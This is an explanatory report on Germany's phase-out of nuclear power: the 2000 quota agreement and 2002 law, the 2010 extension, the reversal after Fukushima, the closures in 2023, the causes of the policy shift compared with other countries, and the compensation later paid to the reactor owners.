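# Germany's Exit from Nuclear Power as a Precedent for Stopping a Technology

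## How Germany gave up nuclear power: the record of decisions

In 2000, a centre-left German government and the power companies agreed to phase out nuclear electricity, a policy known in German as the *Atomausstieg*. A centre-right government postponed the phase-out in 2010, then reversed itself after the accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023. The phase-out is one of the clearer cases of a rich country giving up a working technology by political choice, and people who ask whether governments could slow or stop advanced artificial intelligence now cite it, some as encouragement and some as a warning. Germany made most of its decisions about the phase-out in the eleven years before Fukushima, although the popular account is that the accident frightened the country out of nuclear power within days.

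At the start of 2011 Germany had 17 power reactors, and giving them up meant giving up a bit more than a fifth of its electricity. Accounts differ on the exact share, mostly because they count differently. AG Energiebilanzen's *Energieverbrauch in Deutschland im Jahr 2010* (2011), from the association that compiles the national energy balance, put the nuclear share for 2010 at 22.6% in a first estimate. The revised series in AG Energiebilanzen's *Bruttostromerzeugung in Deutschland nach Energieträgern* (2026) gives 140.6 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) for that year, which is 22.2% of gross generation with the output of pumped-storage plants included and 22.4% without it. *State and Development of Nuclear Energy Utilization* (Bredberg, Hutter and colleagues, 2012), an annual survey for the Federal Office for Radiation Protection, also gives 22.4%. Many accounts say a quarter,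 which fits 2005 better, when the share was about 26%.

### Opposition and the end of building

Opposition to reactors in West Germany began as local fights. In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the building site for a plant at Wyhl, a village near the French border, and the utility never built it. Protesters at other sites adopted the same tactic, and the local groups grew into a national movement. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2023), an overview by a Berlin news service on energy policy, traces the Green Party's origins to this movement. The Greens became a national party in 1980 and entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 1983.

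The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 sent fallout over southern Germany and turned a much larger party, the Social Democrats, against nuclear power. They had backed building reactors while they governed in the 1970s, but a few months after Chernobyl they resolved to leave nuclear power within ten years. In that period the Bundestag had a bill before it to close every plant between 1988 and 1996. Each company could choose its own closing dates within the ten years, and the federal government would compensate it over budgets running as far as 2016, except where a plant had to close on safety grounds. The bill failed, but it had proposed a gradual phase-out with protection for the owners more than a decade before anyone signed an agreement for one.

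Meanwhile the industry had stopped growing. The last construction starts came in 1982, and the youngest reactor, Neckarwestheim 2, entered commercial service in April 1989. The sponsors of the later phase-out law noted that companies had built nothing new for over ten years, partly for economic reasons, and had no concrete plans to build in the next ten to twenty. The sponsors had an interest in making the ban seem minor, but the construction record supports their account. Since nobody was then trying to build new reactors, the main sacrifice was closing plants that already worked.

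### The 2000 agreement and the 2002 law

The Social Democrats and the Greens won the federal election of 1998 under Gerhard Schröder and spent about eighteen months negotiating with the reactor owners. On 14 June 2000, negotiators for four energy companies (VEBA, VIAG, RWE and Energie Baden-Württemberg) initialled an agreement with the federal government (Bundesregierung 2000). The companies committed to respecting the government's decision to end nuclear power, without conceding that it was too dangerous. Both sides stated that they expected no compensation claims to follow.

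The negotiators could have given each reactor a closing date. They chose an electricity quota instead, a fixed amount of electricity that each reactor could still produce from 1 January 2000 before it had to close. The annexes that the Bundesregierung (2000) attached to the agreement give the calculation in four steps:

1. Take a standard life of 32 calendar years from the start of commercial operation, and count to the day how much of it remains after 1 January 2000.
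2. Average the reactor's five best years of output between 1990 and 1999. This is the reference quantity.
3. Add 5.5%, because the companies expected to get more out of the plants through technical improvements and a more open electricity market.
4. Multiply the remaining life by the increased reference quantity.

As a formula, quota = remaining years × reference quantity × 1.055.

Neckarwestheim 2 illustrates how the quotas were calculated. The quota annex is still part of the Atomic Energy Act, the basic German law on nuclear power. Lexmea's *Atomgesetz*, an online edition of the act, gives the reactor a starting date of 15 April 1989 and a quota of 236.04 TWh. Thirty-two years from that date end in April 2021, about 21.3 years after the beginning of 2000. Dividing the quota by those 21.3 years gives roughly 11.1 TWh a year, and taking off the 5.5% gives a reference quantity of about 10.5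 TWh. The reactor would use up its quota in April 2021 if it ran slightly better every year than in its best years of the 1990s. At a steady 10 TWh a year, it could have run until the summer of 2023. Under this system, owners were not rewarded for rushing or penalized for long repairs, but nobody could say exactly when the last reactor would close.

Closing dates became even less fixed because owners could transfer quotas between reactors, generally from older to newer ones and from smaller to larger ones. Less economic plants could then close early while better ones ran longer. Transfers did not change the total, which was about 2,516 TWh for the 19 reactors then in service and 2,623 TWh with Mülheim-Kärlich included. That plant on the Rhine had run only briefly before its licence failed in court. Its owner, RWE, withdrew the licence application and a damages suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate,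 which paid no money in the settlement. In return, RWE received 107.25 TWh, about ten years of output from a large reactor, to generate at its other plants and a few named ones.

The environment ministry, in agreement with the chancellery and the economics ministry, had to approve any transfer of a quota from a newer plant to an older one, unless the newer plant closed for good. By 2006 RWE and Vattenfall had one legal opinion on transfers and the economics ministry had commissioned another. The environment ministry asked for its own, which it then published (Bundesumweltministerium 2007). The transfers mattered because they could keep an old reactor open until a government friendlier to nuclear power took office.

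In return for the owners' agreement to end nuclear power, the government promised that any plant meeting the existing legal requirements could operate undisturbed until then. It also promised not to initiate changes to the safety standard or the philosophy behind it, and not to take one-sided measures against nuclear power, including through taxes. It committed itself to settling the transport and interim storage of spent fuel, because protests and a lack of storage space could shut down a reactor just as a law could. The owners accepted safety reviews every ten years, storage buildings at the plant sites, an end to sending spent fuel for reprocessing from July 2005, and a tenfold increase in their required liability cover, to five billion marks.

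Parliament then turned the agreement into law. The two governing parties introduced the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur geordneten Beendigung der Kernenergienutzung* (2001), and the law is dated 22 April 2002. It changed the purpose of the Atomic Energy Act from promoting nuclear energy to ending its commercial use in an orderly way. It also barred the authorities from licensing new nuclear power stations and set out the quotas in an annex. The sponsors argued in their reasons for the bill that 32 years was long enough for the owners to recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit, and that electricity prices would rise slightly at most. They saw no need to review the law's effects later, because the exit was meant to be "faktisch unumkehrbar" (irreversible in practice), and they wrote that reversing it would cost far more than going ahead.

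### The 2010 extension and the 2011 reversal

Two reactors closed under the phase-out law, Stade in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005, leaving 17 in operation. Angela Merkel became chancellor in 2005, but her first government, which included the Social Democrats, kept the law. The September 2009 election gave her a majority with the Free Democrats, a pro-business party, and the new coalition wanted the reactors to run longer.

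The coalition's bill in the Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Elften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, kept the phase-out but added a second column of quotas to the annex of the Atomic Energy Act, so that a reactor had to close only once it had used up both. According to Clean Energy Wire, this amounted to eight more years for seven of the plants and fourteen for the other ten. The ban on new reactors stayed, so even the government most sympathetic to nuclear power in this period was proposing only to delay the exit.

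The Bundestag debated and voted on this lifetime extension on 28 October 2010, according to its plenary record (2010). Hans-Christian Ströbele, a Green member, brought up the dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart, where people were arguing about whether a properly passed decision could be undone. A member of Merkel's party called back that the majority had decided. Both remarks became awkward for the coalition when its own decision lasted less than five months.

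The earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima on 11 March 2011. Three days later Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on the lifetime extension, and the seven oldest reactors went offline. An eighth, Krümmel near Hamburg, was already idle and stayed off. During the moratorium, Merkel's newly appointed Ethics Commission considered whether the country should keep accepting nuclear risk, and at the end of May the coalition agreed to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

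The Bundestag voted on 30 June. Its official roll call, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011), lists 513 members in favour, 79 against and 8 abstaining. *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*, a chronicle entry by the Federal Environment Agency (UBA), records that the yes votes came from the Christian Democrats, Free Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens, and the no votes mainly from the Left Party. Those no votes were hardly support for nuclear power, since a Bundestag committee report shows the Left asking for the seven oldest plants and their quotas to go at once and without compensation, while the Greens had a rival bill that would have closed the last reactor in 2017.

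The new law cancelled the additional quotas of 2010 and restored those of 2002. It also set a latest closing date for each reactor, which had to shut down when it used up its quota or reached that date, whichever came first. *Dossier Atomausstieg und Lex Asse* (2013) reprints the clause. The table lists these dates beside the year in which each reactor completed the 32 years of operation assumed in 2000, calculated from the starting dates in the annex.

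| Last permissible date in the 2011 law | Reactors, with the year each completed 32 years of operation |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2011 | Biblis A (2007), Neckarwestheim 1 (2008), Biblis B (2009), Brunsbüttel (2009), Isar 1 (2011), Unterweser (2011), Philippsburg 1 (2012), Krümmel (2016) |
| 31 December 2015 | Grafenrheinfeld (2014) |
| 31 December 2017 | Gundremmingen B (2016) |
| 31 December 2019 | Philippsburg 2 (2017) |
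| 31 December 2021 | Grohnde (2017), Gundremmingen C (2017), Brokdorf (2018) |
| 31 December 2022 | Isar 2 (2020), Emsland (2020), Neckarwestheim 2 (2021) |

Five of the eight reactors that lost their right to operate in August 2011 had already passed 32 years of operation, and two more were within eight months of it. Only Krümmel fell far short. The other nine received closing dates between about a year and a half and five years after their 32 years were up. This comparison understates the owners' losses a little, because low-output years and transfers would have carried many reactors past 32 years under the old rules too. According to Clean Energy Wire, the last plant would have closed in 2022 under the original deal, so the end point hardly moved. In its statement on the bill, the German trade union federation (DGB 2011) welcomed what it accurately called the second exit from nuclear energy.

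How drastic the 2011 decision looks therefore depends on which earlier law it is compared with. It shortened the operating lives of the youngest reactors by more than a decade compared with the law in force when the tsunami struck. Compared with the law in force the previous summer, the Bundestag closed a group of old reactors somewhat early and replaced a flexible end date with a fixed one. The sharp change in policy usually attributed to Fukushima mostly reversed another sharp change, made the previous autumn by a coalition only a year in office. Some owners did lose from the fixed dates. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) later found that two of the companies could no longer use substantial parts of their 2002 quotas within their own groups, and compensation followed.

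In June 2011, the Green leaders Künast and Trittin (2011) proposed a constitutional amendment prohibiting the use of nuclear energy for electricity, with a transition until the end of 2022. This would have made the exit much harder to undo, because repealing a constitutional amendment, like passing one, requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The amendment never passed, so the ban still rests on an ordinary law that a simple majority can change.

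### The last winter

Later governments kept to the schedule for ten years. Three reactors closed at the end of 2021, and the remaining three, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, supplied 6.0% of gross generation in 2022, according to the industry association KernD. After Russia invaded Ukraine, gas deliveries fell and prices soared. The closing date, which nobody had seriously questioned since 2011, became the main dispute within Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats.

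In March 2022 the economics and environment ministries, both under Green ministers, published an assessment that advised against running the reactors longer. KernD (2022), the nuclear industry's association, disputed its legal and technical grounds. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act ended only a reactor's right to generate electricity. The operating licence remained valid until the plant received a licence for dismantling, so parliament could change the dates and drop the generation quotas. KernD also objected that the ministries had referred to the standard of the EPR, a newer reactor type, when the actual basis for licensing was Germany's own safety requirements. Parliament later extended operation by amending the act, much as KernD had said it could.

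Over the summer the government commissioned a "stress test" of the electricity grid, which found that a limited extension could help in the coming winter. In September Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister, proposed keeping the two southern plants, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, as a reserve until mid-April and letting Emsland close on schedule. The Free Democrats wanted to keep all three running past mid-April. The two parties could not agree, so in October Scholz used the chancellor's constitutional power to set policy guidelines and instructed the ministers in writing that all three reactors would run until 15 April 2023 and then close.

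Parliament wrote this into the act before the old deadline passed. The plants went into stretch-out operation, running down the fuel they already had. They produced another 7.2 TWh in 2023 and shut down on schedule, although about two thirds of Germans opposed the closure by then, according to Clean Energy Wire. The owners were not asking for more time, because they had ended supplier contracts, reassigned staff and planned their businesses around the exit, and they did not have enough fuel to continue. The companies had stood to gain from delay in 2010, but by 2023 twelve years of fixed dates had given them their own reasons to keep to the schedule.

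In April 2024 the magazine *Cicero*, drawing on internal ministry papers, reported that Habeck had misled the public in 2022 and that the ministries had disregarded experts who considered longer operation safe. Habeck rejected the charge. The Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry, which questioned officials and ministers until shortly before the early election of February 2025. Christian Democrats and Free Democrats on the committee concluded that the ministries had never examined longer operation with an open mind, while Social Democrats and Greens concluded that they had. The inquiry examined how ministers reached a decision affecting three reactors over one winter, and even its harshest findings do not concern the decisions of 2002 and 2011.

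### Whether the decision has held

Germany generated no nuclear power in 2024 or 2025, but political support for the exit has wavered. Friedrich Merz, who as opposition leader had called the closure a "black day for Germany", became chancellor in May 2025. The Christian Democrats had promised in their election programme to examine restarting the most recently closed plants, but their coalition agreement with the Social Democrats contained no such plan. In 2026 Merz called the exit both a mistake and irreversible.

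In late June 2026 a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers wrote to Merz that a restart was technically feasible and sensible, as World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reported. They relied on a study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which concluded that owners could modernise up to 14 reactors, assuming that dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027. In November the expert council of the think tank R21 also called for a stronger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026).

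The law is a larger obstacle to running the reactors now than it was in 2022. *Statusbericht Kernenergie in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2024* (Bredberg, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), the federal waste-safety office's annual survey, reports that every closed power station has received a decommissioning licence and begun to use it. If KernD was right about the licences in 2022, changing the dates in the law could have kept those three reactors running then. That would no longer be enough, because a reactor would now need a new operating licence. The 2002 law forbids the authorities to issue one, a ban that had little practical effect when it passed because nobody wanted to build.

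The former managers list many conditions for restarting reactors. Dismantling would have to stop at every site under consideration, because each month of it removes more equipment that would need replacing, though the Radiant study argues that even heavily dismantled plants remain candidates for several years. The Bundestag would have to amend the Atomic Energy Act and the rules beneath it. The authorities would have to simplify licensing and environmental reviews, and the government would have to create incentives for investors and preserve the remaining expertise in universities and manufacturers. The reactors would also need willing operators, and the signatories concede that the companies that own them do not want to run them under present conditions.

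## Why Fukushima changed policy in Germany: commission reports, surveys and country comparisons

Most Germans already wanted to leave nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) cites Infratest polls that put support for a complete phase-out at 62% in August 2010 and 71% on 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami. It is harder to explain why a conservative government abandoned an extension of reactor lifetimes it had only just passed. Expert advice, public alarm, an approaching state election and a real change of mind by Merkel are all possible reasons, and more than one may be right.

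### The reactor safety review

The government asked for expert advice only after Merkel had announced the moratorium. The environment ministry commissioned the Reactor Safety Commission's review three days later, and the Ethics Commission began work on 4 April. The two commissions' reports therefore cannot explain the moratorium, though they might help explain why the three-month pause became permanent.

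The Reactor Safety Commission had two months to examine 17 reactors. It asked how well each would cope with events worse than its designers had planned for, and graded the safety margins from Level 1 to Level 3. German plants did well on the direct causes of the Japanese accident. According to the Federal Environment Ministry's summary, *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*, the Commission considered a comparable tsunami practically impossible in Germany. Compared with Fukushima, every German plant also had at least one additional secure outside power supply and more emergency generators.

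The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011), a submission by an American campaign group, includes an English translation of the review's main chapter, which gives the detailed results. The two old reactors at Biblis received the highest grade for flooding, while Unterweser did not meet even Level 1 on the documents its owner had supplied. The ten newer reactors were shown to withstand the crash of a Phantom fighter jet. This could not yet be shown for the seven oldest, the same seven that the moratorium had taken offline. That was a reason to close them first, but it was unrelated to the tsunami in Japan, and the Commission had been grading protection against aircraft since 2001.

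The Commission acknowledged that its work was provisional. It had mostly postulated its grading criteria because there was no time to derive them scientifically. It assumed, without checking, that the plants matched their licences. It had not yet reviewed whether the original design limits were correct, although the ministry had asked about this. For most plants, it lacked the information to judge whether batteries and other measures could keep vital systems working through a power failure of ten hours or more. It also rejected combining the grades into an overall score. UBA's *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt* notes that the Commission's report made no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest plants for good. The review gave the government little technical reason for a full exit, but it also did not certify the plants as safe.

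### The Ethics Commission's argument

Klaus Töpfer, a former Christian Democratic environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, an engineer who led the German Research Foundation, chaired the 17-member Ethics Commission. The other members included a cardinal and a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, the philosopher Weyma Lübbe, retired politicians from several parties, the head of the chemical company BASF and the leader of the mining, chemical and energy workers' union. The commission had no reactor engineers or power company executives. Critics could reasonably object to that, though a panel judging whether a risk is acceptable needs engineers less than one estimating how large the risk is.

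The framing of the commission's task is a bigger problem. DW's *Ethical question* (2011), a news report on the commission's televised hearing with about 30 experts, described its job as discussing how long Germany would need to become nuclear-free. The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply's own report, *Germany’s energy transition* (2011), observed that many people who had once asked "yes or no" were now asking "sooner or later". An inquiry that starts by asking when to close the reactors is unlikely to recommend keeping them.

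The commission tried to reach one recommendation from two incompatible views of risk. The usual technical measure multiplies an accident's probability by the damage it would cause. On that measure, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 100,000 people is as bad as a one-in-ten yearly chance of killing one person, since both have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year.

Some members rejected this calculation for nuclear power, a position the report calls categorical rejection. They argued that engineers can calculate probabilities only within assumptions about how an accident might unfold, and that the worst accidents fall outside those assumptions. Societies make roads and buildings safer by learning from failures, but they cannot responsibly let the worst nuclear accident happen in order to learn from it. The damage might also have no clear limit in space or time. On this view, nobody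 has the right to impose such a risk on others, however unlikely the accident is.

Other members held that all energy sources, including coal, dams, wind and nuclear power, do some harm over their life cycles, and that the only sensible method is to compare their risks. Nuclear power could therefore be the right choice in one country but not in another, depending on the available alternatives. These members concluded that Germany in 2011 had less risky replacements, mainly renewable energy and greater efficiency, and should switch to them.

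So both groups could support ending nuclear power as soon as less risky sources could replace it in an ecologically, economically and socially acceptable way. The Ethics Commission thought this possible within a decade. It did not claim to have settled the underlying dispute, and said people could accept its recommendation without opposing nuclear power in principle.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because it depends on what replaces the reactors. Members who compared risks had no reason to close a reactor if coal would fill the gap and do more harm. The report partly acknowledged this by making closure conditional on less risky replacements and saying that fossil fuels could not simply take over. Yet it also treated the moratorium as proof that a less risky supply could replace the 8.5 gigawatts already offline. The moratorium had shown that there was enough electricity without those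 reactors, but not that the replacement power was less risky. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the categorical view that nobody may impose the risk of a nuclear disaster on others, since it lets the owners do so for another ten years.

### Why an accident in Japan should matter

One objection to changing German policy after Fukushima is that no German reactor became more dangerous on 11 March 2011. *A Farewell to Residual Risk* (Kersten 2012), a legal essay, reports that supporters of nuclear power considered Germany's safety record unaffected by the Japanese accident. The Ethics Commission accepted the factual point, stating in its report that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed but that people's perception of them had.

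It gave several reasons for taking the new perception seriously. The accident had happened in a high-technology country, so Germans could no longer assume that competent engineers and regulators would prevent one. (They could more easily dismiss Chernobyl as a product of Soviet design and management.) Weeks after the accident, nobody could say when the crisis would end or how much land it would affect. The wave that hit the reactors was also larger than their designers had allowed for.

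The last of these reasons is the strongest, since it concerns evidence as well as feelings. A safety study estimates the chance of a meltdown if its assumptions hold. The true chance also depends on how often such assumptions fail, and Fukushima was evidence that they can fail even when careful people make them. Someone can therefore rationally judge a reactor to be less safe after such an accident, even though nothing about the reactor has changed.

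The Reactor Safety Commission found that Fukushima's defences were inadequate for a tsunami that, according to literature already available, could be expected about once in 1,000 years. This makes the accident look more like a failure to act on known information than an unforeseeable event. German plants had significant margins beyond a once-in-10,000-years flood. A German observer in 2011 had grounds to trust regulators somewhat less and to demand a review of the design limits, which the Reactor Safety Commission had not yet carried out. Justifying the closure of every plant required further premises, which the Ethics Commission drew from its views on catastrophe and on the available alternatives. People had held both views for decades.

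### What surveys show about public alarm

Goebel and colleagues had a good way of measuring how the accident changed attitudes. The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same households every year, mostly in the first six months. In 2011 about half of its interviews happened to fall before the accident and half after it. The researchers could therefore compare two groups of people who differed mainly in the date of their appointment, using 10,089 people who answered in both 2010 and 2011. In simplified form, their estimate was:

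effect of the accident = change from 2010 to 2011 among people interviewed on or after 11 March − the same change among people interviewed earlier

They also controlled for the month and for lasting differences between individuals. The share of people "very concerned" about environmental protection rose by 6 to 7 percentage points after the accident, an increase of about a fifth. The share who called themselves very unwilling to take risks rose by 1.7 points from a base of about 11%. Life satisfaction and worries about crime, health, jobs and the economy did not change measurably, which suggests that the results do not simply reflect a general shift in mood.

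The rise in concern seems to have come largely from fear of German reactors. It was greater among people living 50 to 80 kilometres from a nuclear plant, but not among those living closer, perhaps because the most worried people had never moved there. In the Infratest poll of 14 March, 70% thought a similar disaster could happen in Germany. The publication of the reactor safety review in May had no detectable effect on concern.

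After the government announced the phase-out on 30 May, concern fell by 8 to 9 points, and Goebel and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the announcement. This is the weaker half of the study. Concern had begun to decline about six weeks after the accident, well before the announcement, and news coverage was fading too. The researchers argue that concern would not simply have returned to normal on its own, because after Chernobyl in 1986 it rose by 10 to 12 points and stayed high for years without any phase-out law. But Germans had more reason to stay worried after Chernobyl, which, unlike Fukushima, dropped radioactive fallout on their gardens and playgrounds.

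The Swiss comparison has a similar weakness. The share of Swiss respondents who ranked environmental protection above economic growth rose by 1.8 points and was still higher at the end of 2011. Goebel and colleagues treat Switzerland as a case without comparable policy action, but the Swiss government had decided in May 2011 not to replace its reactors when they closed. The survey question was also different, and the interviews were about two years apart. The British panel had no question about environmental concern, and its data showed no change in life satisfaction or happiness.

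Even the solid result is about worry over the environment, which is only indirect evidence of support for a particular law and even weaker evidence of why a cabinet acted. The rise of 6 or 7 points is real but modest, and it is consistent with the Infratest figures, where an existing majority for the phase-out grew by 9 points.

### The election in Baden-Württemberg

The accident came sixteen days before a state election in Baden-Württemberg that Merkel's Christian Democrats badly wanted to win. They had governed the rich, industrial south-western state since 1953. Their premier, Stefan Mappus, was among the most outspoken supporters of the lifetime extension, and the state had recently bought a large share of EnBW, the company that owned four of the reactors. Polls already showed a close race. On 12 March, some 60,000 people formed a 45-kilometre human chain from one of the country's oldest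 plants to the state capital, Stuttgart, according to *‘Nuclear Power? No, Thank You!’*, a chapter on Germany's energy policy. Activists had planned the protest before the earthquake.

Mappus lost office despite the moratorium. In the election on 27 March, the Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24.2% and the Christian Democrats fell to 39%. Winfried Kretschmann later became the first Green premier of a German state. Goebel and colleagues found a smaller shift nationally, with support for the Greens rising 1.7 points after the accident.

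Minutes of a 14 March meeting between the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, and industry leaders are better evidence of an electoral motive than the dates alone. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published the minutes shortly before the vote. According to them, Brüderle explained the moratorium by pointing to the coming state elections and said that decisions under such pressure were not always rational. The industry federation said the minutes were wrong. If they were right, they show how one minister from the smaller coalition party saw the decision, which is weaker evidence about Merkel's motives.

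The coalition closed the reactors permanently after losing the state election, which rules out the moratorium having been merely a gesture to be dropped after the vote. The government may have sincerely changed its mind, but it may also have taken the defeat as a warning about the next federal election or wanted to make a future coalition with the Greens possible. Merkel said publicly that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear risk. She may well have meant it and also have considered the upcoming elections. No document or date now public clearly separates conviction from electoral calculation.

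### Why France, Britain and Japan kept nuclear power

The accident alone does not explain Germany's exit, because other countries kept nuclear power after it. Wittneben (2012), in *The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy*, notes that people used the same event both to justify nuclear power and to reconsider it. The table compares conditions in four countries at the time of the accident. The shares are approximate.

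| Country | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Policy before the accident | Anti-nuclear parties | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 22% | Phase-out, postponed in 2010 | Strong Greens, with Social Democrats also opposed | No reactors operating |
| France | 74% | One reactor under construction | Greens who depended on the Socialists | Large fleet, with six more reactors planned |
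| Britain | 16% | New plants planned | One Green MP; Liberal Democrats had agreed not to block new plants | Two large plants under construction |
| Japan | 29% | Raise the share to about half by 2030 | Small opposition parties | 15 reactors restarted by early 2026 |

France had the most to lose from a phase-out because reactors supplied three quarters of its electricity, and the state owned most of EDF, which ran them, and of the company that built them. No other source could have replaced that output quickly. The Greens gained some influence through an alliance with the Socialists, whose government passed a law in 2015 to cut the nuclear share of electricity to half. EDF closed the two oldest reactors, at Fessenheim, in 2020. Parliament dropped the target in 2023, and EDF is now preparing to build new reactors.

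Dependence on nuclear power cannot explain why Britain kept it, since Britain got a smaller share of its electricity from nuclear power than Germany did and has some of the best wind resources in Europe. Johnstone and Stirling (2015), in *Comparing nuclear power trajectories in Germany and the UK*, call the difference between the two countries arguably the most striking in European energy politics. *Climate policies after Fukushima*, a comparison of Britain, Germany and Japan, found muted debate in Britain and essentially no change of policy. At the government's request, the chief nuclear inspector reviewed the British plants and saw no reason to curtail them. German experts assessed their own reactors similarly in relation to Fukushima, but the German government decided to phase them out.

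Politics accounts for more of the difference. Britain's voting system kept the Greens to a single seat in the Commons, and both of its largest parties supported new plants, with construction continuing in 2026 at Hinkley Point and Sizewell. *The Impact of the Fukushima disaster in the UK*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is linked to the German Greens, adds that nuclear accidents and announcements had never brought mass protest in Britain. All but one of Britain's reactors were of unusual domestic designs, which made it easier to present foreign accidents as irrelevant. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2011), a foundation close to the Social Democrats, pointed out that Germany is also more decentralised than Britain or France. State elections give German voters frequent chances to punish a national government, and Britain had no equivalent of the Baden-Württemberg election that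 March.

Japan is the strongest evidence that a severe accident is not enough to make a country abandon nuclear power. It suffered the disaster and shut down its reactors faster than Germany did, but it passed no law to end nuclear power. Each reactor stopped for routine inspection, and owners then needed local consent and later had to meet stricter safety rules before they could restart it. No reactors ran from September 2013 to August 2015. The governing Democratic Party proposed in 2012 to end nuclear power during the 2030s, but it lost the election that December to the Liberal Democrats, who had built up the industry over decades and dropped the plan.

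Japan also had worse alternatives to nuclear power. It has little coal or gas of its own and no power lines to its neighbours, so it replaced the lost nuclear power largely with imported fuel. Germany had domestic lignite, surplus capacity, connections to nine countries and a growing renewable sector. *The politics of phase-out*, a study from the Free University of Berlin, treats the 2011 decision as building on earlier support for renewables and efficiency. German power companies had also long since lost interest in new reactors, whereas Japan had three large manufacturers that hoped to export them. In 2025 the Japanese government dropped its aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power as far as possible and planned for nuclear power to supply about 20% of electricity in 2040. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the Fukushima plant, restarted one of its reactors for the first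 time since the accident.

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2016) found in *Comparing energy transitions in Germany and Japan* that the two countries followed very similar energy paths in the 1970s and 1980s and diverged from the 1990s onward. Because the split began well before 2011, different reactions to Fukushima are unlikely to be its main cause.

Four countries are too few to rank five or six possible causes, particularly when some of the causes led to others. Germany had a phase-out law because the Greens had entered government, and the Greens grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. Still, the comparisons can rule out some simple theories. Britain had low dependence on nuclear power and Japan suffered the accident itself, yet neither abandoned nuclear power, so neither condition is enough to cause an exit. Switzerland got nearly 40% of its electricity from reactors, a much higher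 share than Germany, and still decided not to replace them, so high dependence does not always prevent a decision to leave eventually. The comparison with France is less useful because France differed from Germany in almost every respect.

Comparing Germany's responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima may be more useful. Surveys suggest that Chernobyl alarmed Germans more, yet Helmut Kohl's conservative government created an environment ministry and kept the reactors running. By 2011, the country had a phase-out law to return to, reactor owners who had already agreed to it once, and an industry that had stopped building new reactors. These differences look more important than the level of public fear, although Kohl could also blame Chernobyl on Soviet engineering, while Merkel had no similar explanation for Fukushima.

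## What the phase-out cost: court awards and counterfactual studies

Under a contract, the German government paid the reactor owners about €2.4 billion for closing their plants early. Every estimate of the phase-out's wider effects on deaths, emissions or electricity prices depends on a guess about what Germany would have done otherwise, and those guesses differ widely.

### What the state owed the owners

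E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law as a violation of their property rights. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely rejected the challenge (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). German law always requires compensation for expropriation, but the judges held that expropriation occurs only when the state or someone else acquires what the owner loses. The 2011 law restricted the use of the reactors without transferring them to anyone, so the companies could claim compensation only where the restriction was disproportionate, treated them unequally or breached their justified trust.

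The companies received no compensation for their largest loss, the extra quotas granted in 2010 and later cancelled. The judges reasoned that the quotas were a political decision, and that the companies had done nothing to earn them and had held them too briefly to reorganise their businesses around them. They also accepted that parliament could react to Fukushima although the accident had revealed no new danger in Germany. They wrote that, with a high-risk technology, parliament may take into account an event that changes only the public's awareness of a risk.

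The 2002 quotas had stronger protection because they were compensation for the original phase-out. The closing dates set in 2011 left RWE and Vattenfall unable to use up large parts of their quotas, while their competitors could use up theirs. Parliament could have avoided this by staggering the dates differently, without moving the end of the phase-out.

The judges also protected money that owners had spent on their plants in reliance on the 2010 extension, because owners did not have to expect the same parliament to reverse itself within months. The environment ministry (BMUV)'s draft of the later settlement contract dates the period of reliance from 28 October 2010, the day of the Bundestag vote, to 16 March 2011.

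Parliament had until June 2018 to fix the law, but its amendment never took effect, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020). The amendment was to take effect once the European Commission approved it or stated bindingly that no approval was needed. The Commission's competition department sent only a non-binding letter, but the environment ministry announced that the amendment was in force. The court added that the compensation rule would not have fixed the law even if it had taken effect. The rule required owners to try to sell their unused quotas first, without knowing which terms they had to accept, so they risked either a bad sale or no compensation.

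In 2018 the environment ministry thought total compensation was unlikely to exceed €1 billion, as Dalton (2018) reported in *Germany Approves Draft Law On Compensation For Nuclear Operators*. When the government and the companies finally reached an agreement in March 2021, the total was more than twice that. The Bundestag approved the necessary law in June. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law settles disputes plant operators* reports how the money was divided, and Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase-out legal disputes for 2.9B* (the title is in dollars) describes what the payments were for.

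| Company | Payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | Unused 2002 quotas |
| RWE | €880 million | Unused 2002 quotas, plus some investments |
| EnBW | €80 million | Investments made after the 2010 extension |
| E.ON | €42.5 million | Investments made after the 2010 extension |

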